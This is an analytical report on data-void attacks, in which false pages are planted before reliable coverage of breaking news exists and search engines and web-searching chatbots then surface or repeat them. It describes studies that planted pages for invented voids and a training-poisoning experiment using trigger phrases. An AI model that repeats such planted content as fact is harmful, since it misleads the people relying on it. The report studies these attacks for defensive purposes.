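# False content planted before reliable news coverage exists, and the search systems and chatbots that repeat it

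## What the attack is and what it relies on

Search engines and chatbots answer questions about the news from pages that other people have published. In the first hours after an unexpected event, few of those pages are reliable, and anyone who wants to mislead the public can publish a false account. The attack starts with an event in a small town or one involving a little-known person. Searches for the name jump from almost nothing to a great many. A false page is already online by then, and since there is little else to show, a search engine places it high in the results or a chatbot repeats it as fact. By the time reliable reports appear, some of the people who searched have read the false account and stopped looking.

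In this report, the coverage gap is the time between an event and when a search turns up reliable reporting on it. A planted page is a false page that someone publishes so that search systems will find it. Authoritative coverage means reports from officials, or from news organisations that check facts and correct errors.

### From a web page to an answer

A search engine answers queries from a record of web pages it has made in advance, rather than by searching the live web. Programs called crawlers visit pages by following links from one to the next, and the engine records what they find, a process called indexing. A page that the engine has not indexed cannot appear in its results, however relevant it is.

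A search engine finds pages in its index that match a query and ranks them. Its signals include the text and title of the page, the wording of links, the searcher's location and the behaviour of earlier users, according to Golebiewski and boyd's *Data Voids* (2018). Golebiewski worked on Bing, Microsoft's search engine, and boyd was then a researcher at Microsoft and the institute Data & Society. They describe the engine as a statistical model of which pages satisfied people who typed similar things before. For a town that nobody looked up until this morning, the engine has almost no such history to use. Rank also matters a great deal, because fewer than 3% of Bing queries led anyone to the second page of results.

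A web-searching chatbot adds a step between the search results and the reader. It is built on a large language model, a program trained on a vast body of text so that it can write its own. The training stops at some date, so the model has no information about an event that happened today. When a user asks about one, the chatbot runs searches, selects some of the pages it finds, and writes its answer from them. The selection of pages is called retrieval. Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, explain that retrieval can involve several rounds of searching and sorting, but the user sees only the finished answer with a handful of links. They point out that a reader can notice when an ordinary results page is an odd mix of blogs and forums with no reputable source among them, but that clue is missing from a chatbot's fluent paragraph.

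### Data voids

In Data & Society's *Making Sense of Data Voids*, boyd recalls that people on web forums in 2016 were discussing how to dominate Google's results for terms that hardly anyone used. Golebiewski named the weakness they were exploiting a data void. The 2018 definition covers search terms for which the relevant data is "limited, non-existent, or deeply problematic". The summary of the 2019 edition, Golebiewski and boyd's *Data Voids*, narrows this to queries that turn up few or no results, especially obscure queries. The 2018 definition is more useful because a query can return thousands of pages, none of them trustworthy. This report uses "data void" to mean a search query for which little or no reliable material exists.

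Most voids do no harm. Golebiewski and boyd's example is Harrold-Oklaunion, a place in Texas with roughly 500 residents. Search engines showed a count of tens of thousands of results for it, but the first page was mostly entries that weather and property sites generate automatically for every town in the country. This hardly mattered, because almost nobody was searching for it. Nieman Lab's *Watch your language* (2019) describes an even more innocent case. In 2004 the organisers of a contest made up the phrase "nigritude ultramarine", which appeared nowhere on the web, and offered prizes to whoever could get a page to the top of Google for it. A well-known blogger beat the professionals with a single post that readers linked to, and the post still ranked first fifteen years later.

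The 2019 edition sorts the voids that manipulators exploit into five types:

- In breaking news, an event sends people searching for a place or a name, and manipulators publish for those searches before legitimate reports exist, as they did after the 2017 church shooting in Sutherland Springs, Texas.
- With strategic new terms, manipulators coin a phrase, build up their own pages around it and then push it into wider use, often through the news media.
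- Outdated terms are phrases that people go on searching for after writers have stopped producing material about them, which leaves room for a manipulator's newer pages.
- Fragmented concepts arise when two phrasings of one subject lead to separate clusters of pages, so that people who choose different words read different accounts.
- Problematic queries are loaded or disturbing searches, such as "did the Holocaust happen?", that go on returning bad pages until somebody publishes good ones that outrank them.

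Breaking-news voids differ from the other types, which can last for years and which a manipulator can fill slowly. A breaking-news void opens within hours, immediately attracts many searchers, and then fills as newsrooms cover the story. The Resource Centre on Media Freedom in Europe, summarising the 2019 report, describes this type as "naturally cleaned up". Defenders can therefore wait for the void to fill, which they can't do with the other types, but they can hardly prepare because nobody knows in advance which town or surname will matter. In a passage quoted by Nieman Lab, Golebiewski and boyd thought search engines could deal with problematic queries and forgotten terms much more easily than with breaking news.

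*Filling the Data Void* (EC, Copeland and colleagues, 2020) compared search interest with news coverage for a set of known cases and found that some mainstream coverage came before the peak in searches each time. Breaking-news desks can publish something perhaps 20 minutes after an event, but these early reports contain little detail because confirming facts takes time and newsrooms hold back the names of suspects and victims until the authorities confirm them. Meanwhile, eyewitness accounts circulate alongside rumour and deliberate falsehood. EC and colleagues therefore describe a mixture of good information and garbage, and they doubt that "void" is the right word for it.

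It makes more sense to think of a separate coverage gap for each question about an event than one for the whole event. After a violent attack, a search for the name of the town may find a sound report within half an hour, while a search for the attacker's identity or motive will find nothing reliable until the police speak.

The types also combine, and a planted page can be much older than the event that brings it readers. "Crisis actor" once meant someone who plays a victim in an emergency drill. After the 2012 school shooting at Sandy Hook, conspiracy theorists used it to allege that real victims were performers, and for years their pages had little competition from other pages. A huge number of people then looked the phrase up after the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida.

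### Three conditions

The attack needs people who want an answer, a shortage of reliable answers, and a system that answers anyway.

The first two are easiest to see in a case with no attacker. In early 2020, people noticed the word "coronavirus" on old bottles of the disinfectant Dettol and began asking whether it could kill the new virus. *Data deficits*, a 2020 report from First Draft, an organisation that worked on online misinformation, dates the questions to about 25 January. The fact-checking group Africa Check replied on 4 February and its British counterpart Full Fact on 17 February. The report argues that the supply of reliable information always trails demand, so such deficits can shrink but never disappear.

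For most kinds of data void, the manipulator has to get people to search for particular words, through a forum post or a conversation. Guerra and colleagues call this priming. Their experiments assume that the priming has worked, so they don't measure how hard it is. A breaking event removes most of the need for priming, but not all of it. Someone who searches only for the name of a town will see whatever ranks highest, and an elaborate invention may appear only for people who have already heard part of it.

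As for the third condition, boyd writes that search engines in those years never displayed the message "there is not enough information here". Their designers had built them to always return something. Chatbots largely do the same. Guerra and colleagues invented 56 harmless data voids, published one page to fill each, and put questions about them to three web-searching chatbots. When a chatbot used or cited the planted material, it included a warning only 26.8% of the time. The companies running these systems directly control this condition, but not people's curiosity or the supply of news reporting.

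Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, list nearly the same conditions but are less alarmed by them. They argue that for a chatbot to repeat a false claim, a user must ask a highly specific question about a poorly covered topic and the chatbot's safeguards must then fail, which they think will seldom happen to ordinary users. This argument is persuasive for obscure topics on a quiet day. It is weaker for breaking news, when a great many people ask about the same poorly covered event within a few hours and only the safeguards can keep the chatbot from repeating the claim.

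### What the attack is not

Timing matters in this attack only because the planted page has to be online before reliable reports are. The attack is different from what computer security already calls a "timing attack", which means measuring how long a computation takes and inferring a secret, such as an encryption key, from the differences.

Honest early errors are harder to separate from planted content. The day after the Dettol claim went viral, the British newspaper The Sun ran a story about shoppers amazed that the product killed the virus, and we need not assume that anyone there meant to deceive. Silverman (2015) found that news websites put far more time and resources into spreading questionable claims than into checking them. A planted page differs in intent, because its author knows that the account is false and publishes it to be found. A search system cannot observe intent, and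 its ranking software may treat a mistaken report and a planted one much the same. A planted claim also becomes an honest error once a careless newsroom picks it up. A defence that looks for corroboration, meaning support from sources that did not copy the claim from one another, can therefore help against both, while one that looks only for known bad actors will miss the mistakes.

Training-data poisoning targets a different part of the system. The attacker plants documents in the text that a developer will use to train a future model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of various sizes from scratch, up to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), on text that included documents pairing a trigger phrase with gibberish. Including 250 such documents made every model produce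 gibberish when given the trigger, while 100 were too few to affect any of them. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. However, making a model produce gibberish is very different from making it state a false news story as fact. The method is also far too slow to exploit a coverage gap, because the documents must be in place before training and take effect only afterwards.

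The US standards agency NIST (2025) makes the same distinction in its classification of attacks on AI, separating attacks on training from attacks on a model in use. The second group includes indirect prompt injection, in which hidden instructions on a web page hijack the model reading it. A planted page needs no hidden instructions, because the chatbot repeats its false content just by reading and summarising the page, as it was designed to.

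People confuse the two routes, and there is a dispute over which one explains why chatbots repeat false claims from the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites linked to the Kremlin. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation and sells data on it to AI developers, tested ten chatbots on these claims, and a third of the answers repeated them. Sadeghi, an editor at NewsGuard, attributes this in *AI and Data Voids* (2025) to "LLM grooming", a deliberate effort to corrupt the models. Alyukov and colleagues criticised the test for its obscure prompts and unpublished method, and ran their own that April. Of 416 answers from four chatbots, 5% supported the false claim and 8% referred to a Pravda site. Nearly all of those references came in reply to narrow questions about details that mainstream outlets had never covered. They argue that if the network had corrupted the models,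 references to it should have appeared in answers to all kinds of questions.

They are probably right about the links. The study is small (13 prompts on a single day, with chatbots that are now old), and Alyukov and colleagues' *Additional methodological details appendix* (2025) adds that each chatbot's own software determined whether to search the web. A false answer without a link could therefore have come from training or from a search. A data void also doesn't rule out manipulation. In January 2025, after a Russian strike on the Ukrainian city of Kryvyi Rih, Russian state media reported the death of a Danish F-16 instructor named Jepp Hansen. Denmark's military denied that he existed. Before the report, searches for the name turned up little except an obscure nineteenth-century immigrant to America. Sadeghi found several chatbots repeating the story as fact.

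## How long the gap lasts and how many people search during it

How many people get a false answer after an event depends on when searches peak and decline, when the planted page becomes findable, and when authoritative coverage of the same question does. The attacker needs the planted page to be findable before the authoritative coverage, while people are still searching.

A reliable report closes the gap only once a search engine has indexed it and ranked it high enough for people to see. A planted page must also be indexed and ranked before people see it. Guerra and colleagues recorded some indexing times in their experiment with 56 invented voids, which is discussed later with the other tests.

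### The exposure formula

Let s(t) be the number of searches per hour at t hours after the event, and p(t) the chance that an answer given at that moment carries the false claim. If the planted page becomes findable at time P and the reliable report at time R, then:

exposure = ∫ s(t) × p(t) dt, from t = P to t = R

To get the expected number of false answers, you multiply the number of searches in each hour of the gap by the chance of a false answer in that hour, and then add up the results. If the reliable report comes before the false content, the expected number is zero.

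In an invented example, searches start at 100,000 an hour and halve every six hours, for a total of about 866,000. The planted page can be found from hour 2 and the reliable report from hour 10. Ignoring p for now, about 414,000 searches, or 48% of the total, fall in the gap. The table shows the same event with other timings.

| Planted page findable | Reliable report findable | Searches in the gap | Change |
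|---|---|---|---|
| Hour 2 | Hour 10 | 414,000 | – |
| Hour 2 | Hour 5 | 201,000 | −51% |
| Hour 6 | Hour 10 | 160,000 | −61% |
| Hour 0 (already online) | Hour 10 | 593,000 | +43% |
| Hour 6 | Hour 5 | 0 | −100% |

Publishing the reliable report five hours sooner cuts the number of searches during the gap by about 51%. Delaying the planted page by only four hours cuts it by about 61%, because people search more in those hours. Delaying the planted page from hour 2 to hour 3 removes about 75,000 searches from the gap, while moving the report from hour 10 to hour 9 removes about 33,000. If interest peaks late, though, the busy hours come near the end of the gap, and publishing the report sooner removes more searches.

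How quickly people lose interest also matters. If the original timings hold but search volume halves every hour, three quarters of the searches happen before the planted page is findable, and only about 36,000 fall in the gap. If volume halves once a day instead, about 674,000 searches fall in the gap, but that is only 19% of a much larger total, since most people search after the reliable report is out.

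The chance of a false answer, p, is harder to estimate than any of these times. It would be about a third based on NewsGuard's March 2025 test of chatbots on claims from the Pravda network, but 5% based on the test by Alyukov and colleagues a month later. Neither test was about an event a few hours old, so these rates are only illustrations. At those rates, the 414,000 searches would produce about 138,000 or 21,000 false answers. That range is wider than any change of timing in the table would produce, except closing the gap entirely.

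The formula is also a simplification. It stops counting at R, so it misses later exposure to planted pages, which stay online and which chatbots may keep using. It assumes that news coverage doesn't affect the number of searches, but coverage can send people to a search engine. It also counts searches rather than people misled. One worried person may search five times, and someone who reads a false answer may not believe it.

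### How quickly people search

Outsiders can rarely measure s(t) for a real event. Golebiewski and boyd plotted searches containing "Sutherland Springs" from September to mid-December 2017, and these were close to zero except around the shooting in early November. That confirms the spike, but we can't tell from a chart by date whether searches halved in two hours or in ten. Google scales its public data so that each term's maximum is 100, so the data show when searches peaked but not how many there were.

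Using the Google data, EC and colleagues took the peak week of searching for each of their known data voids and marked when news articles appeared and when people edited the relevant Wikipedia pages. They would have liked an hourly record of the results people actually saw, but none is public. Only the search companies could work out exposure from their own logs, so everyone else has to infer it from publication times.

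The length of the gap varied widely among the cases they plotted. In February 2020 a faulty app delayed the results of the Democratic caucuses in Iowa, and people began searching for claims that someone had rigged the vote. The Seattle Times, MSNBC and other outlets addressed those claims while searches were rising, and in some cases slightly before, so there was hardly any gap. After the Sutherland Springs shooting, the Washington Post and FactCheck.org corrected a false claim that antifa, a loose left-wing movement, was responsible, but only hours or even days after searches had died down. Smaller outlets, including the San Antonio Express and a few blogs, were much quicker, and EC and colleagues think their pages probably showed up in early results.

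Searches for "crisis actor" peaked on the morning of 21 February 2018, nearly a week after the Parkland shooting. The evening before, CNN had interviewed a survivor, David Hogg, to rebut the claim that he was a crisis actor, and the interview seems to have prompted many of the searches. Vox and USA Today were also debunking the claim that morning, so most people who searched then could have found a sound answer. People who had looked up the phrase in the preceding six years were less likely to find one.

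These timelines probably make the gaps look shorter than they were. They record when an article was published, but search engines may not have ranked it until later. Newsrooms also update their stories, so an article with an early timestamp may not have included the relevant information until hours later.

### How long corrections take

*Analysing How People Orient to and Spread Rumours in Social Media* (Zubiaga and colleagues, 2016) provides the standard early measurement. Journalists identified rumours in Twitter posts about nine news stories, including the Charlie Hebdo attack, the Sydney siege and the Germanwings crash. For each rumour that proved true or false, they looked for the tweet that resolved it. The median time to resolution was about 2 hours for true rumours and more than 14 hours for false ones. This may be partly because one official statement can confirm that something happened,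 while it often takes an investigation to show that something did not.

Attention faded much sooner than that. Tweets about an unresolved rumour got a burst of retweets in the first few minutes, which faded in under 20 minutes. Users retweeted denials least, whether or not the rumour was true. The 14-hour figure covers only rumours that somebody resolved on Twitter while the researchers were collecting data. The journalists found a tweet that resolved the rumour for 129 of the 227 rumours that turned out to be true or false.

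Shao, Ciampaglia and colleagues (2016), in *Hoaxy*, got a similar number by a cruder method. Over about three months from October 2015, they collected some 1.3 million tweets linking to 71 fake-news sites and 155,000 linking to six fact-checking sites. They compared the two sets' tweet volumes over time at different lags and found the best match when fact-checking trailed by about 13 hours. They give the typical lag as 10 to 20 hours. This method compares total traffic, so it is weak evidence about how long any particular claim went uncorrected.

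Both studies describe Twitter a decade ago, before chatbots searched the web. Professional fact-checkers looked slower still in *Political Fact-Checking Efforts are Constrained by Deficiencies in Coverage, Speed, and Reach* (Wack, Duskin and Hodel, 2024), which followed 135 false, misleading or unsupported claims about the 2022 US midterm elections. The median first fact-check came four days after the claim appeared and three days after its peak. By then, 79% of the posts about the claim were already out. For 32% of the claims that got a fact-check, the first one took more than a week.

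Their method is unusually well suited to measuring what people could find. They typed a short description of each claim and the words "fact check" into Google and looked through the first ten results. However, they counted only pages that were labeled as fact-checks and came from sources rated as credible and unbiased. They did not count ordinary news stories that contradicted the claim, so reliable coverage may have existed well before the four days were up.

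More importantly, the four-day median understates the wait because it covers only the 63 of 135 claims that ever got a fact-check. Across all 135 claims, the median wait has no finite value, because more than half were still waiting when the study ended. Fact-checkers covered all nine claims about statistically improbable results, but only 6 of the 32 about people being kept from voting. Wack and colleagues attribute this to an understandable preference for claims that are easy to disprove over first-person accounts. A planted story about an incident in a small town is more like the first-person accounts, so an attacker could expect a longer gap than the median suggests.

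### Community Notes

The most detailed recent timings come from Community Notes, the correction system on X. Volunteers write a note about a misleading post, and other volunteers rate the note. X shows the note to everyone once people who usually disagree have rated it helpful. X releases the data, so researchers can time each stage.

Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues followed 237,677 posts from October 2022 to June 2024 for *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (2024). The median helpful note appeared 18.1 hours after the post, and the mean was 61.4 hours because some notes took days. Half of a post's reposts came within 6.25 hours on average. Reposts aren't searches, but they give some idea of how fast attention fades. The invented example above uses nearly the same rate. If reposts fell off steadily at that rate, about 87% of them would have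 happened by hour 18.1. That is close to the figure Laprevotte (2026) takes from earlier studies in *Needs More Ratings*, which is roughly 80% of engagement.

Newer studies find somewhat shorter medians, but the mean has not come down:

- The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation that studies extremism and disinformation, found a median of more than 15 hours, according to ISD's *The trust consensus paradox*.
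- Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi and colleagues (2025), in *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd*, put the mean at 65.7 hours, with data up to May 2025.
- For health posts, *Better with Experience* (2026) has separate medians for the two stages. It took 6.1 to 7.1 hours for someone to write a note, depending on the type of post, and another 6.4 to 7.3 for raters to reach a verdict. Medians do not strictly add up, but the total must be somewhere around 13 hours.

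A figure of 6 hours also circulates, but it usually covers only the second stage. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, from the American think tank R Street Institute, gives a median time to a verdict of 6.0 hours for notes written by AI and 6.3 for notes written by people. Comparing the 6 hours with the earlier 18 would wrongly suggest that the system had become three times as fast.

AI does not appear to have closed the gap. X has let AI programs propose notes since September 2025. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who run the system at X, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that their own AI writer produced 52% of the notes rated helpful in June 2026. When it and another writer both proposed a note on a post, it was first 60% of the time. But people still rate the notes, and a note effectively needs ten ratings before X will show it.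 R Street found no statistically significant difference between AI and human notes. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) tested their own AI writer, whose successful notes took a median of 7.4 hours to reach helpful status, compared with 5.9 for human notes.

AI writers also start late, because X offers them a post only after users have shown doubt about it, for instance by requesting a note or asking X's chatbot whether the post is true. The median post is 185 minutes old when it enters the largest feed, although a tenth of posts get there within 9 minutes. Laprevotte estimates that X then takes about 65 minutes to include ratings in its calculation and hold a successful note before showing it. Together, these two waits take more than four hours, not counting the time needed to write and rate the note. In the invented example, about 38% of all searches have happened by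 then.

As with fact-checks, the averages cover only corrections that were published. X published 91,670 of the 857,256 notes that contributors wrote between November 2025 and August 2026, or about 11%. Many notes are poor, and Razuvayevskaya and colleagues found that contributors often write one just to argue that a post needs no note, so the other 89% are not all failed corrections. But ISD found that accurate, well-sourced notes about politically charged events often went unpublished, and that the system falls behind in natural disasters and outbreaks of political violence. Coverage gaps are most likely to open during such events. The medians above come from all kinds of posts, so notes on breaking news may take longer to appear.

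A claim can also keep spreading after the gap ends. In *Community Notes Across Platforms*, Arora, Aouidef and Goel (2026) took 340 claims that had drawn helpful notes on X during one week in May 2026 and looked for them on Bluesky, a rival network. They found 140 of the claims there, in 916 posts. Of those posts, 48% went up after a helpful note correcting the claim already existed on X.

### Gaps of minutes

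The gap is much shorter in financial markets. A company or government can immediately deny a false report about itself, and traders stand to gain or lose money depending on whether the report is true. Shao and colleagues mention an early case from Hurricane Sandy in 2012, when false reports of flooding at the New York Stock Exchange were corrected in less than an hour. In the three best-known cases since then, prices moved within minutes. The false claims spread through social media and news feeds, with little or no help from search engines, but the damage still depended on how quickly corrections followed.

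On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted a deliberately false report that two explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The Dow Jones index of American shares fell by about 1% in roughly three minutes. The news agency and the White House denied the story within minutes, and the index had recovered about six minutes after the post. The Syrian Electronic Army, a hacker group that supported the Syrian government, claimed responsibility. Unusually for a planted claim, this one came from an account that many people would have used to check it.

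The false press release about Vinci, a French construction company, was also deliberate. It reached news agencies shortly after 4 p.m. in Paris on 22 November 2016 and said that the company had found serious accounting errors and dismissed its finance director. Bloomberg published headlines almost immediately, and the shares fell about 18% within minutes. Vinci formally denied the claims within the hour, and the shares recovered most of the loss by the close. France's market regulator later fined Bloomberg €5 million for publishing without checking, but an appeal court reduced the amount.

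A faster correction could hardly have helped the people who sold in those first minutes. When nearly all the exposure comes that early, checking the claim before publishing it is the only measure with much effect. In Vinci's case, that would have meant phoning the company.

The third case may have been an honest mistake. On the morning of 7 April 2025, as share prices fell because of President Trump's new tariffs, posts on X claimed that his economic adviser Kevin Hassett had said the president was considering a 90-day pause for every country except China. CNBC put the claim on screen, and Reuters published it, citing CNBC. The S&P 500, down more than 4% earlier in the session, was briefly up more than 3%. The White House called the report fake news about 20 minutes after it spread, and most of the gain vanished.

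A television interviewer had asked Hassett that morning about a 90-day pause, and Hassett had replied only that the president would decide. Most likely, somebody misheard or carelessly condensed this exchange. No public evidence shows that anyone invented the headline to move the market, but nobody has ruled that out. CNBC admitted to airing unconfirmed information, and Reuters withdrew its story. A reader who saw the claim from both outlets might have taken that for corroboration, although one had copied the other. Two days later Trump did announce a 90-day pause on the higher tariffs for most countries, excluding China, so a system that had learned on Monday to reject the headline would by then have been wrong.

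## How search engines rank pages about an event that is hours old

Ten minutes after an attack on a church in a small town, people might start searching for the town's name and the word "shooter", a query the search engine has never handled. Google (2019) put new queries at 15% of those it receives each day. Most are presumably old questions in new words, which existing pages can answer, but questions about a sudden attack are new, so older pages can't answer them.

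### Ranking without a history

Microsoft's *How Bing delivers search results*, last updated in March 2025, lists Bing's main ranking factors in rough order of importance: relevance, quality and credibility, user engagement, freshness, location and language, and how fast the page loads. Several of these factors work badly for an event that is minutes old.

Bing measures relevance partly by the wording of links, but hardly anyone has had time to link to a page about the attack. The words on the page, which its author chooses, therefore matter more. Both big engines can match words by meaning as well as by spelling, so they can probably identify the query as being about a violent crime, but that doesn't help them determine which account of the crime is true.

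Credibility depends partly on a site's reputation, which Bing measures by the kinds of sites that link to it. Microsoft gives the example of a well-known news site, which has a higher reputation than a brand-new blog. A new page has few links of its own, whether it is true or false, but it can benefit from its site's reputation. According to Google's guide to its ranking systems, they mostly assess individual pages but also use signals about whole sites. A newspaper's report can therefore start with an advantage, and perhaps so can a post on a big forum or social network, where anyone can write.

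User engagement data covers which results people clicked, whether they stayed on the page and whether they reworded the search. In the first hour, search engines have little of this data, and it comes from people who don't know the answer. Someone who reads a shocking false story to the end produces much the same data as someone who found what they were looking for.

Freshness is the only ranking factor that works as well as usual when an event is hours old. It lifts new pages above older pages about the town, and gives the same boost to a false page and a true one published at the same time. If the true page doesn't exist yet, only the false one benefits.

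Search engines have good reason to use freshness ranking, which places newer pages higher when a query seems to concern something recent. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, people who searched Google for news got old stories about New York. Krishna Bharat, who worked at Google, created Google News to fix this, and it launched a year later. Google now has several systems that it calls "query deserves freshness". A search for "earthquake" ordinarily brings up advice on preparing for one, but after a recent earthquake it may bring up news.

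### Las Vegas and the move towards authority

On the night of 1 October 2017, a gunman in Las Vegas killed at least 58 people at a concert. Police announced they were looking for a woman who lived with him. According to a report carried by KQED, a public radio station, anonymous users of the message board 4chan decided that the killer was her former husband, who had nothing to do with the shooting. His Facebook page suggested he was a liberal, which made the story attractive to the board's far-right users.

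For a few hours the next morning, anyone who searched Google for the misidentified man's name saw two 4chan threads accusing him. According to The Outline's *The algorithm is innocent*, the threads were in "Top stories", a highlighted box above the ordinary results. A correction in the Daily Dot adds that they appeared there only for searches about him, not for general searches about the shooting.

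*After its 4chan slip-up* (Robertson, 2017) gives Google's explanation. Its software had detected a burst of searches for a rarely used term, the man's name, and had created a Top stories box for it, in which it favoured fresh pages over more authoritative ones. The rumour therefore both produced the burst of searches that made the name look like news and supplied the fresh pages to fill the box. According to *Google and Facebook Criticized for Spreading Misinformation About the Las Vegas Shooting* (Huddleston, 2017), Google told reporters that the 4chan page should not have appeared and that its algorithm replaced it "within hours".

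Robertson argued that the name "Top stories" overstated what the box offered, since Google would not explain how it chose the pages beyond its extra focus on freshness. Google's news service already drew on a shorter list of approved sites, and Robertson suggested either using a longer list of that kind for the box or removing the box. Either change would probably have meant that searches for the wrong man's name showed no box, which would have been a better result.

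In *Elevating quality journalism on the open web*, from early 2018, Google announced that during breaking news and crises its systems would put more emphasis on authoritative results than on factors such as freshness or relevancy. The change applied only in the United States at first. The announcement does not mention Las Vegas, but it addresses the same fault. A year later, Google described its systems as preferring authority to recency or exact word matches "while a crisis is developing". Ranking by exact word matches can favor a planted page, which can easily repeat the searcher's words, over a careful news report that may not contain them.

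For this to work, the engine has to detect the crisis. Google's *Our latest investments in information quality in Search and News* (2020) reported that the time to detect breaking news had fallen from as much as 40 minutes to a few minutes. In the invented example used earlier, about 64,000 searches happen in the first 40 minutes and about 8,000 in the first five. Faster detection protects those early searchers only if a false page is already online. If the planted page becomes findable at hour 2, the slower system would also have detected the event in time. Google has not published how much these changes reduced the number of false pages people see, so outsiders don't know how well they worked.

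Authority is also only a stand-in for truth. Google acknowledged in a 2019 paper that its algorithms cannot determine whether a page about current events is true. They rely on signs of expertise and trustworthiness, such as links from other sites. Google also pays people to rate search results against written guidelines. It uses their ratings to judge whether a proposed change to the ranking is an improvement, but not to move individual pages up or down.

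A search engine can promote an authoritative page only if one exists. After the Las Vegas shooting, reputable newsrooms soon published plenty of good reporting on the attack, but they had little reason to write about an uninvolved man. Google's 2019 paper lists data voids among its unsolved problems for this reason. Google has since added a notice that results are changing quickly, which at least alerts searchers that reliable sources may not have covered the topic yet.

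Reliable videos take even longer to appear. In the same paper, Google notes that journalists need time to make and upload a factual video after an event, and that people with conspiracy theories can be quicker. YouTube, which Google owns, used to return the videos that best matched the search terms. It now favours authoritative sources when its systems detect breaking news, and it can show a panel with a written news report until reliable videos are available.

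Microsoft says that Bing may adjust its ranking when someone is exploiting a data void, but it leaves the low-quality pages in the index. Users who clearly want a particular page can still find it, even if it isn't credible. This policy is reasonable for a researcher studying propaganda, but harder to apply to someone who has just heard a false name and searches for it to check whether it is true. Their query may look exactly like that of someone who wants the false story.

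### Sutherland Springs and the headline

The church shooting in Sutherland Springs came five weeks after the one in Las Vegas. As searches for the town shot up, people on several forums began coordinating to make the killer look like a member of antifa. They started on Twitter and Reddit because search engines gave those sites prominence when little else was available, according to the 2019 edition of Golebiewski and boyd's report, which Nieman Lab quoted at length. They linked "Antifa" first to the town and then to the gunman's name, once it was known.

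They also used fake accounts to ask journalists on Twitter whether the killer had left-wing connections and to point them to misleading posts. Even a journalist who found nothing would have lost time for accurate reporting, so the tactic could lengthen the coverage gap as well as exploit it.

According to the 2018 edition by Golebiewski and boyd, within hours the group had influenced the first page of results and got "Antifa" into the suggestions that appear as people type. Golebiewski, who worked on Bing, was unusually well placed to see this. But the edition has no figures for how many people saw the suggestion or clicked on the pages, and no hour-by-hour record of the results. The case is good evidence that the method can work, but it is hard to tell from it how far the claim spread.

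A Newsweek journalist wrote about the campaign in an article headlined "'Antifa' Responsible for Sutherland Springs Murders, According to Far-Right Media". Search pages shorten long headlines, so people saw "'Antifa' Responsible for Sutherland Springs Murders…", without the attribution. To anyone who only glanced at the results, a respectable magazine seemed to have confirmed the false claim. Nieman Lab found Google still showing the shortened version two years later.

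Newsweek had written a different headline for social media that began by attributing the claim to the conspiracy theorist Alex Jones, so cutting off its end would have done less harm. Yahoo republished the article with the worse headline.

A few months later, Google announced that it would give more weight to authority. That change would not have prevented the problem and could have made it worse, because Newsweek was the sort of source it would move up. The engine could not detect that the last four words of Newsweek's headline reversed the impression given by the first six. Vice later ran an article whose headline began with "No", which stays visible when the headline is cut short, though Golebiewski and boyd warn that even a denial spreads the association.

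### Suggested searches and trending lists

Suggested searches reduce the need for priming, because they can show a rumour to someone who has typed only a town's name. Bing's software generates suggestions mainly from the popularity of related searches, but also uses signals such as recent trends, location and language. If enough people look up a rumour, it can become a suggestion, and some of those who see it will look it up too. In the exposure formula, the suggestion moves people from a query with a low chance of a false answer to one with a much higher chance.

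A trending list works similarly, except that people see it without searching. It shows terms whose use has suddenly risen. The software counts mentions, so people who post a name to say it is wrong also help keep it on the list.

Google tries to withhold an autocomplete suggestion when its systems detect that the query may not lead to reliable pages. For elections, it also removes suggestions that could be read as claims about how to vote, even true ones. It acknowledges that these systems are imprecise. Withholding suggestions seems to be one of the defences that inconvenience users least, since anyone can still type the whole query. In a coverage gap, though, it depends on spotting the bad query within minutes.

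A knife attack in Southport, a town in north-west England, shows how widely a false name can spread through these features. Shortly before noon on 29 July 2024, a 17-year-old attacked a children's dance class there and killed three girls. That afternoon, an invented Muslim-sounding name for the attacker began circulating on X. Channel3Now, a website that presented itself as an American news channel, published the name as fact and added that he was an asylum seeker who had arrived by boat. Police said that day that the attacker was in fact born in Cardiff. His parents were from Rwanda.

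The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found that X users had mentioned the false name more than 30,000 times by the following afternoon, and that X had listed it as a trending topic in Britain. When people searched for Southport on TikTok, the app suggested another search saying that police had arrested a man of that name. It was still doing so after the police had said the name was wrong. These findings concern social media companies' own search and trending features, and are not evidence that Google or Bing ranked the Channel3Now article highly.

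The police could say that the name was false but could not easily release the real one. Forces in England do not normally name suspects before charging them, and courts can ban the naming of defendants under 18. Contempt of court law also restricts what anyone may publish about a suspect after an arrest, to avoid prejudicing the jury. On 1 August, partly because of the false claims, a judge allowed the media to name the defendant, who was about to turn 18. For nearly three days before that, people looking for the suspect's name could find only a false one. Police forces have since changed their guidance on what to disclose.

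On the evening of 30 July, a crowd attacked police outside Southport's mosque. Over the following week, riots broke out in towns and cities across England and in Belfast, and some of the rioters attacked mosques and hotels housing asylum seekers. It is easy to tell this as a story in which a website published a false name and a country rioted. The official inquiries support something more limited:

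- Ofcom, the regulator of online services, concluded in October 2024 that there was a clear connection between online activity and the violence. That covers everything people posted that week, including calls to attack particular places, and not just the false name.
- The Home Affairs Committee of the House of Commons found in 2025 that the lack of official information had left a vacuum in which misinformation grew. It could not determine whether publishing more would have prevented the disorder.
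- The police inspectorate for England and Wales, also reporting in 2025, found no conclusive evidence that any group had planned and coordinated the disorder. It pointed to deprivation, anger about migration policy and falling trust in the police as underlying causes.

The order of events also counts against the simplest account. Much of the worst violence, including the attack on a hotel in Rotherham, came on the weekend after the judge's decision, when anyone could look up the real name. Perhaps the correction came too late to change minds, or many rioters no longer cared about the name, if they ever had. Nobody has measured how many rioters had seen the name or how many had found it by searching.

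It isn't clear that the Channel3Now article was planted. Pakistani police arrested a man in Lahore who had worked on it, but they concluded that he had copied the claim from social media, and a court soon released him for lack of evidence. The BBC found that the site was a commercial operation that made money from crime stories, and found no evidence that the Russian state was behind it. The site's operators may only have wanted to publish the story early, even if whoever invented the name meant to deceive.

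### Does searching help people check a claim?

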